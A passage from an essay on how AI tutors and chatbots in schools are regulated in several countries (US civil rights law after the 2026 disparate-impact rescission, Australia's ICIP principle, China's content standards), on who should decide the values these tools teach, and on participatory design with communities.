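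Under the standards, suppliers should test products with a diverse range of users, but there is no limit on how much worse a product may work for one group. General equality law does more to limit such gaps. The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination and requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this second duty because it never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court didn't accept the supplier's refusal to disclose details of its training data as an excuse. A school authority that buys an AI tutor without asking for results by ethnic group could breach the same duty.

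### Australia

Australia's education ministers agreed on a national framework for generative AI in schools in 2023. Its six principles cover teaching and learning, wellbeing, transparency, fairness, accountability, and privacy and security. The framework guides the states and does not bind suppliers directly.

Under fairness, schools should use generative AI in ways that respect cultural rights, including Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP). The other four places have no close equivalent to this provision. ICIP covers the stories, languages, designs and knowledge that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities hold in common. Copyright protects identifiable authors for a limited time, so it leaves much of this heritage unprotected.

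Suppose a teacher in Sydney asks the essay chatbot for a Dreaming story (an Aboriginal account of creation and law) in the style of a particular community. An LLM can produce a fluent imitation, perhaps of a story that only certain people may tell. A chatbot that respected Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) would decline, or offer a version the community had approved for schools. A buyer can test this with twenty such requests, if the communities concerned have agreed on the right replies. It is much harder to test whether the model learned from such stories without permission, because a company that builds on someone else's LLM often doesn't know what is in the training data.

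### The United States in 2024

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, which includes nearly all American public schools. Other laws cover sex and disability. In November 2024 the civil rights office of the federal education department explained how these laws apply to AI. The U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes 21 invented cases that could lead the office to open an investigation. Several of them involve the kinds of system that researchers have audited:

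- A teacher fails the only two English learners in a class because a detector wrongly flagged their essays as AI-written. The detector makes far more errors on essays by non-native speakers.
- Software recommends punishments using past disciplinary records, which reflect years of harsher treatment of Black students. The principal replies to parents that it can't be biased because it doesn't know anyone's race.
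- A dropout predictor that uses race puts red flags beside students' names, and an assistant principal keeps flagged students out of college visits.
- Proctoring software mistakes the eye movements of a student with a vision impairment for cheating.
- An adaptive test for a gifted programme rewards speed, and the school refuses a boy with ADHD the extra time his support plan gives him.

In most of the 21 cases, someone complains and the school keeps trusting the software. A school that read the document carefully would have learnt to investigate complaints and let staff overrule the system, but the document doesn't give an acceptable error rate.

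### The end of disparate impact

A rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms one group, whatever the intention. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI restricted such rules. EducationCounsel (2026), an American education law and policy consultancy, explains that a school broke the old regulations if its policy had a significant disparate impact by race and either served no legitimate purpose or had an equally good alternative with less impact.

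Suppose a Chicago school uses software to choose pupils for advanced maths, and it picks 30% of white pupils and 15% of Black pupils. That gap alone wouldn't have broken the earlier federal rule, but officials could have asked the school to switch if a rival product picked 28% of white pupils and 22% of Black pupils, and the pupils it picked did just as well in the course. Now officials would have to show that the school treated pupils differently because of their race.

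The change came on 24 July 2026, when the U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) took effect. Its stated grounds are that Title VI originally covered only intentional discrimination, that the old provisions raised constitutional concerns, and that they caused confusion and cost schools money. It follows an executive order of April 2025 and a similar rule of December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025).

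In its press release, the U.S. Department of Education argued that the old provisions let "demographic data alone" establish a violation, and so pushed schools into racial balancing. EducationCounsel correctly replies that this misdescribes the legal test, which always allowed a school to justify its policy. But a school might still have evened out its numbers by race to avoid a long investigation, even one it would have won. Education Next's *The End of Disparate Impact?* describes the relief for administrators who feared intrusive investigations over school discipline. The press release gives no example of a school found in violation on data alone, so it is hard to tell how common the problem was.

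When the U.S. Department of Education (2026) withdrew a separate set of guidelines on vocational courses, it objected that they treated any gap between groups as a sign of discrimination, when students might simply have chosen different courses. That is a fair point about enrolment in welding, but it applies much less to a gap in an AI tutor's error rates, because pupils don't choose to have their essays misread.

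Sixty organisations condemned the change on the day the department announced it. Their joint statement, *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026), argues that discrimination isn't always overt and that the old test existed to remove unjustified barriers when better alternatives were available. It also criticises the department for giving the public no chance to comment. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law predicted that districts would be more likely to keep harmful policies if they knew nobody would investigate (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology told K-12 Dive that the change comes as research increasingly shows AI in schools "unintentionally harming students".

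Woelfel's adverb makes the test depend on intent, which is the central problem for educational AI because such a test was made for people, who can have motives. Some companies' models gave essays labelled "Black" more praise and less criticism, but nobody at those companies need have wanted that result. Even a school that learns of such a pattern and keeps the software hasn't clearly broken the law. In a 1979 case about sex discrimination, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, and that accepting the effect isn't enough. Ignoring repeated complaints can still count as evidence of a motive.

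### Which fairness tests still carry federal weight?

Here is roughly where the July rule leaves the main tests, as far as race and the education department are concerned.

| Test | Weight under Title VI since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Change only the student's stated race and compare the replies | Still strong, because a difference may be different treatment |
| Check whether race is an input | Still strong |
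| Compare how often each group is flagged or admitted (statistical parity) | Not enough for a case, though it may support other evidence |
| Compare error rates or accuracy (equalised odds, ABROCA) | Same |
| Look for an equally good system with a smaller gap | No longer a legal test in itself, but may suggest that a school's stated reason is false |
| Use a different cut-off for each race to equalise errors | Likely to count as discrimination |

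Wisconsin would be in an awkward position if it were still running its dropout predictor, because the predictor used race to estimate each child's risk. The simpler model based mostly on schools' characteristics would be safer for the state, although it could flag Black pupils just as often.

Intent also matters when a school tries to narrow a gap. In July 2026 the Justice Department found that the medical school of the University of California San Diego had violated Title VI. EducationCounsel reports that the school had stopped considering race and begun to consider hardship, such as parents' income and education. The department called this a racial proxy adopted to achieve diversity. On this reasoning, a college that gives its last place to an applicant from a poor family could violate Title VI if it does so to change its racial mix, but not if it only wants to help the poor. A college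 that never considered race and ended up with a less diverse class would not be questioned. This is consistent if intent is what makes discrimination wrong, but people who care about the effects on students will think it is backwards.

The July rule leaves much of federal law unchanged. It covers only race, colour and national origin, so schools still have to make adjustments for disabled students, and the proctoring and ADHD cases should have the same outcome as before. NJSBA's *U.S. Department of Education Rescinds Title VI Regulations*, from New Jersey's school boards association, quotes a passage that leaves schools' duties over racially hostile environments unchanged. Schools must also keep compliance data and provide it on request. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), a law firm's advice to universities, adds that such data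 can be the best evidence that an institution had no discriminatory intent. This gives schools a reason to keep auditing their software, though a cautious lawyer might advise them not to look for gaps they don't plan to fix.

### The guidance withdrawn in December

On 3 December 2026 the US Education Department announced that it was withdrawing 118 guidance documents. According to *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026), it wanted to curb "federal micromanagement" and called the documents outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary. They include the 2024 AI guidance (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). A letter from Education Secretary Linda McMahon explains that the department has stopped treating such documents as statements of its "current interpretation, policy, or enforcement position" (quoted in Knott, 2026, *ED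 Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs*).

This is separate from the July rule, because the AI guidance didn't depend on disparate impact. It analysed its race cases as different treatment, a hostile environment or a failure to support English learners, and it stated that it had no legal force of its own. A school that did what the schools in those 21 cases did could still be breaking the law. Schools have lost a prediction of when the department would investigate, and a list of examples that a principal could understand without a lawyer.

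English learners have lost more. In early November the education and justice departments withdrew seven other civil rights documents, which they described as "no longer enforceable" (Walsh, 2026, *What a Trump Admin. Review of Civil Rights Guidance May Mean*). Their subjects included protections for English learners (The EDU Ledger, 2026, *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents*). A 1974 law still requires schools to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers and lets individuals sue. The two pupils the detector accused may therefore have a claim, but they are less likely to find a federal official who will pursue it for them.

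In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Education told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI for tutoring, teaching materials and careers advice, and stressed privacy and parental involvement.

### State law and private suits

The July change didn't directly take away any right to sue from private citizens, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that they couldn't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Only the government could enforce those provisions. Private citizens can still sue over intentional discrimination. A bill described in the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Scott Statement on ED and HHS Eliminating Disparate Impact Provisions* would let students and parents sue over disparate impact again, but Congress hasn't passed it.

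State law now matters more. Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states where institutions may still be liable for the effects of neutral policies. A 2003 Illinois law lets people sue public bodies over disparate impact by race, national origin or sex, so the Chicago school with the lopsided maths programme could still be sued. California bans discrimination by anyone who receives state funding, and the Lassen News opinion piece *U.S. Department of Education guts civil rights protections for students* urges the state to go further than the rules Washington has dropped.

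Few states have laws specifically on AI in schools. In *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, Knox (2026) singles out Oklahoma, where a teacher must review AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom and AI can't be the main basis for a grade or for holding a child back. Knox wants every district to go further and buy only tools that pass a bias test, in which an evaluator submits nearly identical work with different names and writing styles. Knox doesn't mention another advantage of the test: comparing the replies after changing a name is relevant both to states that look at effects and to a federal government that looks for different treatment.

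None of this is settled. Nixon Peabody expects lawsuits against the July rule, especially because the department skipped public comment. The federal government may also challenge the states. EducationCounsel points out that the April 2025 order told the Justice Department to look for legal flaws in state rules on disparate impact. Its *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025) records another order, of 11 December 2025, on a national policy framework for AI. Student Defense (2025), an advocacy group, objected that the December order aims to stop states from dealing with AI's risks. Republicans dropped the federal policy on disparate impact in school discipline in 2018, Democrats restored it in 2023, and Republicans have since dropped it again. The legal test could change during a district's five-year contract for a tutor, which is a good reason for the district to write its own limit on gaps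 into the contract.

### China

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold core socialist values. The official list has twelve values, including patriotism, harmony, equality, justice and the rule of law. The article that sets this requirement also forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. It requires developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other characteristics when they choose training data and design algorithms.

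China has set numerical requirements for meeting the duty on content. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When human reviewers sample 1,000 of the answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about Chinese history and the political system, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss those topics.

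This criterion is more precise than any the other four places have for fairness. It has the usual weakness of such criteria, since a chatbot can recite patriotic sentences without making pupils more patriotic. It also shows that a government can measure compliance with a value precisely and still leave officials to decide which answers count as right.

China's Ministry of Education issued additional guidelines for schools in 2025, which bar primary pupils from using open-ended generative AI on their own. For young children, at least, China's rules are closer to New York City's than to Sydney's. Older pupils may use generative AI more freely, but no pupil may submit its output as their own work. Teachers may not let it replace them or leave student assessment to it, and schools should choose tools from approved lists.

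An executive order of July 2025 requires US federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order doesn't cover schools, but it might still affect them if companies adjust the models they sell to everyone in order to win federal contracts.

### The same word, opposite designs

The five sets of rules have more in common than their politics would suggest. The EU, Oklahoma and China all limit how far software may judge a student without a person involved, and all five places restrict what companies can do with children's data. A teacher override, a way to complain, strong filters and real data deletion will be useful in every market. The rules disagree more about what their shared terms mean.

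| Word | One design | An opposite design |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Look for racial gaps in results, and change the system to narrow them (EU, England) | Treat each student without regard to race, and don't adjust for gaps (US federal government) |
| Safety | Notice when a pupil is distressed (England) | Don't infer emotions from a face or voice (EU) |
| Respect for culture | Hold back stories that a community hasn't agreed to share (Australia) | Teach the state's account of the national culture (China) |
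| Truth | Avoid ideology (US federal purchasing) | Uphold an official ideology (China) |

Some of these conflicts are less serious than they look. A chatbot can meet both England's and the EU's requirements on distress if it relies only on what a pupil writes. A developer can measure racial gaps in every market and narrow them by collecting better data or writing clearer questions, neither of which treats pupils differently because of race. American law becomes a problem when the remedy is a separate cut-off for each race. The law is less clear when a developer has two equally accurate models and picks the one with the smaller racial gap. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of its racial results, but people had already sat that exam and were counting on their scores. Choosing a model before it has scored anyone should be easier to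 defend, though no court seems to have decided this for schools.

The conflict over political content has no such solution. If a sixteen-year-old in Munich asks the essay chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, a good answer describes the army killing protesters. Giving that answer in Shanghai would break the law. The company can sell two versions or stay out of one market. The algebra tutor could be nearly identical in all five cities, with different paperwork and perhaps different names in its word problems.

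## Who should decide which values count?

Governments can decide what an essay chatbot tells pupils about Tiananmen Square because they can punish the company that makes it, but this power doesn't show that they have a right to decide. Parents, teachers, cultural communities, pupils and AI companies also claim authority over what children learn, and philosophers were arguing about most of these claims long before chatbots existed.

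### The democratic state

The political theorist Amy Gutmann gave one of the best-known accounts of how to divide authority over education in *Democratic Education* (1987). *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society* (Sherry, 1988) explains how she built it from the strengths and failings of three older theories. Plato wanted the state to decide what a good life is and teach every child to want it. Locke gave the authority to parents. A theory associated with Mill gave it to professional educators, who would stay neutral and leave each child as many choices as possible.

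Gutmann argues, against Plato, that it is undemocratic for a state to impose even a correct view of the good life on people it hasn't persuaded. She also argues that parents shouldn't have all the authority, because children are also future citizens and some parents, such as racist ones, won't prepare them to reason with others. Neutral educators aren't enough either, because we want children to learn to tell good lives from bad ones as well as to choose freely.

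Gutmann argues that citizens should decide educational policy democratically, within two limits, even though they will sometimes decide badly. The first limit, nonrepression, rules out policies that stifle children's ability to think critically about different ways of life. The second, nondiscrimination, rules out policies that keep some children from an education good enough for citizenship. Both limits come from democracy itself, because a majority that broke them would take away other people's future share in ruling.

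A school board could therefore vote to have the essay chatbot use local examples or refuse to write whole paragraphs, but not to have it hide that historians disagree about a war. Nondiscrimination in Gutmann's sense is weaker than most fairness measures, though. An AI tutor could teach one group noticeably less than another and still satisfy it, as long as everyone learned enough to take part in politics.

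Gutmann argues that the national government should set minimum standards, local governments should be able to add to them, and teachers should stop local majorities from simply passing on their own beliefs. Sherry finds the theory persuasive but some of its practical applications superficial.

A deeper worry is that the state would educate the people who later judge it. Brighouse points out in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy* that a liberal state needs its citizens' free endorsement, which makes it puzzling that the state may regulate their education. If a state-owned chatbot had spent ten years telling pupils that their government was fair, their agreement at eighteen would be little evidence of free endorsement. Gutmann can reply that nonrepression requires the state to teach pupils to criticise it. A buyer can test a chatbot for this by asking it for the best arguments against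 fifty government policies and having the opposition parties mark the answers.

### Parents

*Parental Rights* (Moschella, 2020), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues for putting parents first. On this view, close relationships create obligations, which are heavier the closer the relationship and the needier the person. Parents' obligations are especially heavy because no relationship is closer than the one that brought a child into existence, and no one is needier than a baby. Parents can't hand over their obligation to love the child, and since children can't make important decisions themselves, whoever has the duty to care for them must have the authority to decide.

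On this view, parents' authority doesn't come from the state, which may step in only to stop abuse or neglect, prevent serious harm to public order, or set minimal educational standards. Moschella also appeals to conscience, arguing that telling parents not to worry about what school teaches because experts have taken over would be like telling a Catholic not to worry about missing Mass because someone more devout will go instead.

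The argument explains well why a government can't move a baby to a better home just because one is available. It is less clear that it gives parents control over every lesson. Parents must love their child themselves, but they can leave other tasks, such as filling her teeth, to professionals, and teaching algebra seems to be one of those tasks. Parents have a stronger claim over teaching about religion, sex and family life. Even then, the claim covers only their own child, so it can justify taking her out of a lesson but not changing what the tutor tells the other 29 pupils.

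### The child, now and later

Joel Feinberg's right to an open future gives children a claim against both parents and the state. Small children can't yet use some adult rights, such as choosing a religion, but other people can violate those rights in advance. In Feinberg's example, cutting off a baby's legs would violate its right to walk down the pavement, even though the baby couldn't use that right for another year.

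In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum argues that this derivation fails. The example is misleading because cutting off a baby's legs already violates the baby's right not to be injured. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now, and a baby hasn't decided anything. Millum also distinguishes three versions of the right. A strong version keeps open every option an adult might permissibly choose, which is implausible, while a weak one protects only the child's developing ability to choose, which hardly anyone disputes. A moderate version protects a reasonable range of options, but Feinberg gives no method for identifying them.

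The moderate version can still help a school, because some choices are much harder to undo than others. Putting cricket in a thirteen-year-old's word problems doesn't limit what she can study later, but if an AI tutor moves her to an easier maths course that stops before quadratics, she may not be able to study engineering. A school can require a teacher to review the move to an easier course without settling what else a child's future should include.

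Children may also want a say before they grow up. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's with little regard for the children's views. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats the case as a test of whether a fifteen-year-old may decide on her own education. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which almost every country except the United States has ratified, takes a middle position. It lets children express views on matters that affect them and requires adults to give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity.

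### Teachers, communities and companies

Teachers can claim authority because they know the subject and the class and have to deal with an AI tutor's mistakes. Gutmann thinks they need enough independence to resist local majorities, but warns that too much leads to "the insolence of office". American teachers' unions have recently won some control by contract. Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, reports that Anthropic accepted legally binding terms in November, after Microsoft did so in September. Anthropic may use pupils' and teachers' information only for authorised educational purposes, schools control how long the company keeps it, and families must be able to learn what data its products collect and what those products' limitations are. These terms give schools much more power over data than over what a model teaches.

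Cultural communities have a claim to a say in which values count because people need a culture to make choices. The philosopher Will Kymlicka defended minority rights on this ground, but he distinguished between protecting a group from outsiders and letting it restrict its own members. For example, a community could stop a company from putting its sacred stories in a chatbot, but couldn't have the chatbot teach its girls less science. Gutmann (2010), in *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship*, similarly warns that mistaking a group's power for legitimate authority to educate turns children into a means of passing on a culture.

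Companies have the weakest claim to choose values but often choose them anyway. The best argument for letting them choose is that somebody has to set a model's defaults, because a chatbot with no instructions about abortion will still say something when a pupil asks. A company can also refuse to sell a government a tutor that teaches contempt for a minority, as a decent textbook publisher would. But voters can't remove a company's executives, and schools can't easily stop using its products. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that Google announced in November 2026 that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI. The Los Angeles school district, which had blocked generative AI for its students two months earlier, said it was reviewing the announcement.

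### Universal rights or self-determination?

So far the argument has assumed a democracy with a shared idea of rights. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association asked the UN how a declaration of human rights could apply to everyone without just stating the values of Western Europe and America. In the 1990s some Asian leaders argued that their societies put order and family ahead of individual freedom. A ministry could make the same argument today against an American chatbot that encourages teenagers to question their elders.

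Amartya Sen replied to leaders who invoked "Asian values" that Asia has no single set of values. Its traditions include old arguments for tolerance and freedom as well as for obedience, and the leaders had chosen the ones that suited them. His argument is strong against rulers who claim to speak for a culture, but weaker against a small community that has openly debated a question and reached an unusual answer. The American Anthropological Association, which had questioned universal human rights in 1947, endorsed human rights in 1999.

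Gutmann distinguishes culturally neutral values, which would suit all cultures equally, from cross-cultural values, which people in many cultures can defend for their own reasons. No value is neutral in this sense, but some are cross-cultural. A Muslim, a Catholic and an atheist might all want a tutor to tell the truth and not humiliate a child. A supplier is therefore wrong to call its defaults neutral, but it might still be able to defend them to most of the families who use them.

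International law recognises both universal human rights and the authority of parents and communities over education. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that education should strengthen respect for human rights, and also gives parents a prior right to choose the kind of education their children receive. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) lets Indigenous peoples control their own schools and teach in their own languages, but requires them to respect everyone's human rights in doing so. Communities therefore have wide authority over how and in what language children learn, but much less over whether girls learn as much as boys, and the law does not settle most of the hard cases in between.

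### What should a sex-education chatbot say?

Suppose a fourteen-year-old in an English school asks a sex-education chatbot how condoms work, what to do about an older boyfriend who won't take no for an answer, and whether sex before marriage is wrong.

The question about condoms has a correct answer, and every serious theory of authority forbids giving a false one. Parents can object to their child hearing it at fourteen, but they can't have the chatbot mislead her classmates. The question about the boyfriend concerns the student's safety. Even Moschella lets the state act against abuse, so the chatbot should tell her that she can refuse and put her in touch with an adult who can help. Families should not be able to switch this off.

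The question about marriage is harder. Telling her to ask her parents respects their role, but she may have chosen a chatbot because she can't ask them. If the chatbot gives a verdict, a company or ministry has settled a religious question for her. Describing what different religious and secular people believe, and why, fits nonrepression best. A devout parent can object that presenting the family's faith as one option among several teaches her that it is optional. That is true, and no wording avoids it. But the same parent would object more to a verdict, and refusing to answer would also teach her something.

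A chatbot shouldn't answer every question with a survey of views. If a gay pupil asks whether there is something wrong with him, a balanced list of opinions would imply that his standing is open to debate. Under Gutmann's ideal of civic equality, the chatbot can report that some religions disapprove of gay relationships, but it should say plainly that he has the same rights as everyone else and deserves the same respect.

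Parents may still want their child to miss the lesson. Montgomery County's schools in Maryland introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters in 2022–23. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Bolsters Religious Rights in LGBTQ Book Case* reports that the district at first told parents about the lessons and let children opt out, then stopped because this became too burdensome. According to SCOTUSblog's *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2025 that the parents who sued should get a preliminary injunction. In a dissent quoted by Religion News Service, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that "simply being exposed to beliefs contrary to your own" doesn't violate religious freedom, and predicted chaos if schools had to give notice of every lesson that might offend.

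Altman (2025), in *Rights Against Influence and Subversion*, distinguishes steering parents (trying to shape their choices) from subverting them (trying to frustrate their goals). Refusing opt-outs steers parents, because free schooling becomes an incentive to expose their children to ideas they may dislike. It could also count as subversion if the school's purpose is to stop parents passing on values that the state opposes. By this test, a school that buys a chatbot to explain contraception has a better case for refusing opt-outs than one that buys it to make religious children less religious, even if both chatbots give the same answers.

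An LLM makes opting out much harder to arrange. Parents can read a storybook before the lesson, but no one can read a chatbot's answers in advance. A school could give parents a fair idea of them by publishing ten sample answers to each of the hundred most common questions. But it couldn't stop a pupil withdrawn from sex education from asking the algebra tutor about sex unless it blocked the subject there too.

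English law has a sensible way to divide authority between parents and children as the child gets older. Parents can normally withdraw a child from sex education, though not from the biology of reproduction in science, until three terms before her sixteenth birthday. After that, she can choose to have the lessons. A chatbot's settings could follow the same timetable.

### Designing with the people affected

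None of these theories determines exactly what a tutor should do, so somebody has to work that out with the people concerned. Participatory design, the oldest method, began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions and researchers worked together to let workers shape the machines entering their workplaces. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, stress that its aim was democratic control as well as better software. Designers learn how people work, users learn what the technology could do, and both consider alternatives before anyone builds anything.

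Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* (2020) also asks which users take part, who benefits and who is harmed. Costanza-Chock, who is transgender, describes an airport body scanner whose operator had to press a button for male or female. The machine compared each body with a standard one of that sex and flagged trans passengers as a risk. A test on typical travellers would have missed this problem. Design justice therefore starts with the people a system is most likely to fail, and treats the designer as a facilitator rather than the expert. For the algebra tutor, that might mean starting with deaf pupils and those who share one phone with three brothers. Design justice also looks first at what already works locally, so the process could lead to funding a homework club instead of the tutor.

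Shobita Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman, in Issues in Science and Technology (2024), support this approach by citing the failure of One Laptop per Child, an MIT project that gave computers to poor children around the world. The computers were hard for the children to use and often broke, many places lacked reliable electricity, and the content did little for local educational goals. Local teachers could have predicted most of these problems. But one failure doesn't show that participation would have made the project succeed, and Parthasarathy and Katzman accept that their approach may be slower and harder to scale.

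### What teachers and pupils asked for

Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven designed a tool with American middle-school teachers whose pupils used AI maths tutors. The teachers wanted to see which pupils were really stuck without having to look away from the class at a screen. Their tool, Lumilo, was a pair of glasses that showed symbols above pupils' heads, for example when a pupil was struggling or misusing the software. In an experiment with 286 pupils in 18 classes, published in 2018, pupils learned more when their teachers had the glasses than in ordinary lessons with the tutor. The gap between stronger and weaker pupils also narrowed, which is unusual for educational technology.

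Holstein and colleagues then asked teachers and pupils about 24 further design ideas. Teachers wanted more help spotting which pupils needed them and judging whether their help had worked. Pupils wanted to ask for help without being embarrassed in front of classmates, to get emotional support from people rather than software, and to have more control over how the school used their data. A symbol above a pupil's head helps the teacher see who needs her, but it takes away some of the pupil's control over that data. If the designers had consulted only teachers, they might never have learned of this problem.

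In Denmark, high-school teachers of Danish couldn't control the chatbots their pupils brought in. Bilstrup and colleagues worked with these teachers for several months, and Elmqvist and colleagues describe what they built. Pupils label the emotion in sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, train a language model on their labels, test it and try again. Labels pooled from several classes train stronger models, which those classes then receive. Pupils also rate arguments from good to bad, which shows them how human judgements get into an LLM. The teachers gained a way to use AI for close reading, rather than to avoid reading closely. But the work took time that schools rarely have, and the community of teachers hasn't grown beyond the pilot school.

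Pupils can also look for faults. Luis Morales-Navarro, Yasmin Kafai and colleagues reported in 2024 on a two-week American workshop in which 13 teenagers aged 14 and 15 built small machine-learning apps and audited each other's. Afterwards, all 13 could identify biases in an app and suggest what in its data or design had caused them, and the audits gave them ideas for improving their own apps. A school could run a similar workshop on its algebra tutor, but the tutor's supplier could ignore what the pupils found, whereas the teenagers could change the apps they had built.

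### When a community controls the data

Researchers usually want data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. This does little for peoples whose stories outsiders have been reusing for a century without asking. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published four further principles known as CARE:

- Collective benefit: the community should gain from the use of its data.
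- Authority to control: it should decide who uses the data and for what.
- Responsibility: those who use the data should answer to the community for how they do so.
- Ethics: the community's own values and welfare should guide the work from start to finish.

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster owned by five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, shows what a community can achieve when it controls its own language data. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition that it says is about 92% accurate. It also made an app that helps learners with pronunciation. Te Hiku acts as guardian of the recordings, and its licence allows uses that benefit Māori. It turned down an American company that wanted to pay for speech data.

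People probably gave their voices so readily because they trusted the organisation asking. In this case, then, community control helped to produce the data. But community control can't protect recordings already online. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model partly on te reo Māori from the web, and members of Te Hiku's team objected in 2023 that nobody had asked Māori. Te Hiku also answers to five tribes rather than to all Māori, so other Māori could dispute its decisions.

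A school that buys an AI tutor for an Indigenous language can ask which body authorised the use of the data, on what terms, and what happens if that body withdraws permission. The last question is awkward for suppliers, because deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

### Consultation without power

On 1 September 2026, *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) told families in Los Angeles how they could help decide on AI in their schools. The same day, officials announced that software now blocked all generative AI on students' laptops and tablets. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that this surprised the school board as well as parents. People who were about to give their views learned that officials had already made the biggest decision for that school year, though the block may be wise and the district is still reviewing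 its policy.

In research cited by Elmqvist and colleagues, Delgado and others found that most participation in AI projects comes after designers have settled the main choices, and Corbett and others found that most projects inform or consult people without sharing control. Elmqvist and colleagues also cite Mona Sloane, who calls the worst cases "participation washing".

Organised pressure seems to have achieved more. Merod's *A summer of AI bans in schools* (2026) reports that campaigns by parents, teachers and other residents pushed for the restrictions in both Los Angeles and New York. Hidalgo's *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (2026) says that parents' organising forced New York's pause. But campaigners don't represent everyone. LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reports mixed reactions to the Los Angeles restrictions from students and education experts.

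The remedy for empty consultation is to say in advance what participants can decide. For instance, a panel of parents and pupils could veto data sharing but only advise on price. But Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community process can overcome the cost of training the largest models, so participants mostly influence how a supplier adapts one. They can still influence a good deal, including an AI tutor's languages, examples and tests.

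### Who takes part, and can they agree?

People who volunteer for a panel tend to have time and confidence. The San Francisco parents who spoke to researchers about school choice nearly all had degrees, although the policy was meant to help poorer families. Instead of asking for volunteers, a school authority can choose panel members by lot, pay them, and provide childcare and interpreters. Ireland used a randomly chosen assembly of 99 citizens to discuss abortion before its 2018 referendum, so the method can handle subjects at least as divisive as AI in schools. Small groups still need reserved places, because a panel of 30 chosen by lot will more likely than not include nobody from a group that makes up 2% of families.

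Members of a group also disagree with each other, and its leaders may not speak for its girls or its dissenters. Designers can interview people separately and record minority views. This won't produce agreement, but it will keep designers from reporting a consensus that doesn't exist.

Children's capacity to take part in these decisions depends on the question, though critics of youth participation can say that children don't understand data or long-term interests well enough. English law already lets under-16s consent to medical treatment if they understand it well enough. A seven-year-old can say that an AI tutor's voice frightens her, and a sixteen-year-old can have a sensible view on who should read her chats, but neither should have to negotiate the contract.

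Consultation takes time and money. That is a serious objection for a single school, which can't spend months designing a tutor, but a much weaker one for a government. Before launching its AI textbooks, South Korea could have consulted a few thousand parents and teachers for a tiny fraction of what it spent on the textbooks.

Even a representative, well-informed group may have no collective preference. Suppose parents, teachers and pupils have equal votes on how the chatbot should handle disputed moral questions.

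| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Send pupils to their parents | Survey of views | Official answer |
| Teachers | Survey of views | Official answer | Send pupils to their parents |
| Pupils | Official answer | Send pupils to their parents | Survey of views |

Two of the three groups prefer referring pupils to their parents over giving a survey of views, two prefer a survey over an official answer, and two prefer an official answer over referring pupils to their parents. Whichever option the school adopts, a majority would prefer another. If the school votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes determines the outcome.

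The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't fully solve this. When people may rank three or more options in any order, no voting rule can always do all of the following: produce a consistent group ranking, follow the voters when they are unanimous, compare two options using only how people rank those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator.

If the options lie on a single scale, such as how many hints a tutor gives before the answer, and everyone prefers numbers closer to their own favourite, the middle voter's choice will win a majority vote against any other. A school can also ask how strongly people feel, which rankings don't show. But values such as privacy, faith and fairness don't lie on one scale, so a panel that weighs them should publish the order in which it voted, since that order can affect the result.

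### Majority rule, minimums, settings and opt-outs

Majority decisions are quick, and they suit choices everyone has to share, such as whether to buy an AI tutor. But the same people can lose every time. If nine-tenths of a district speaks English, its Dagbani speakers could lose every vote on language.

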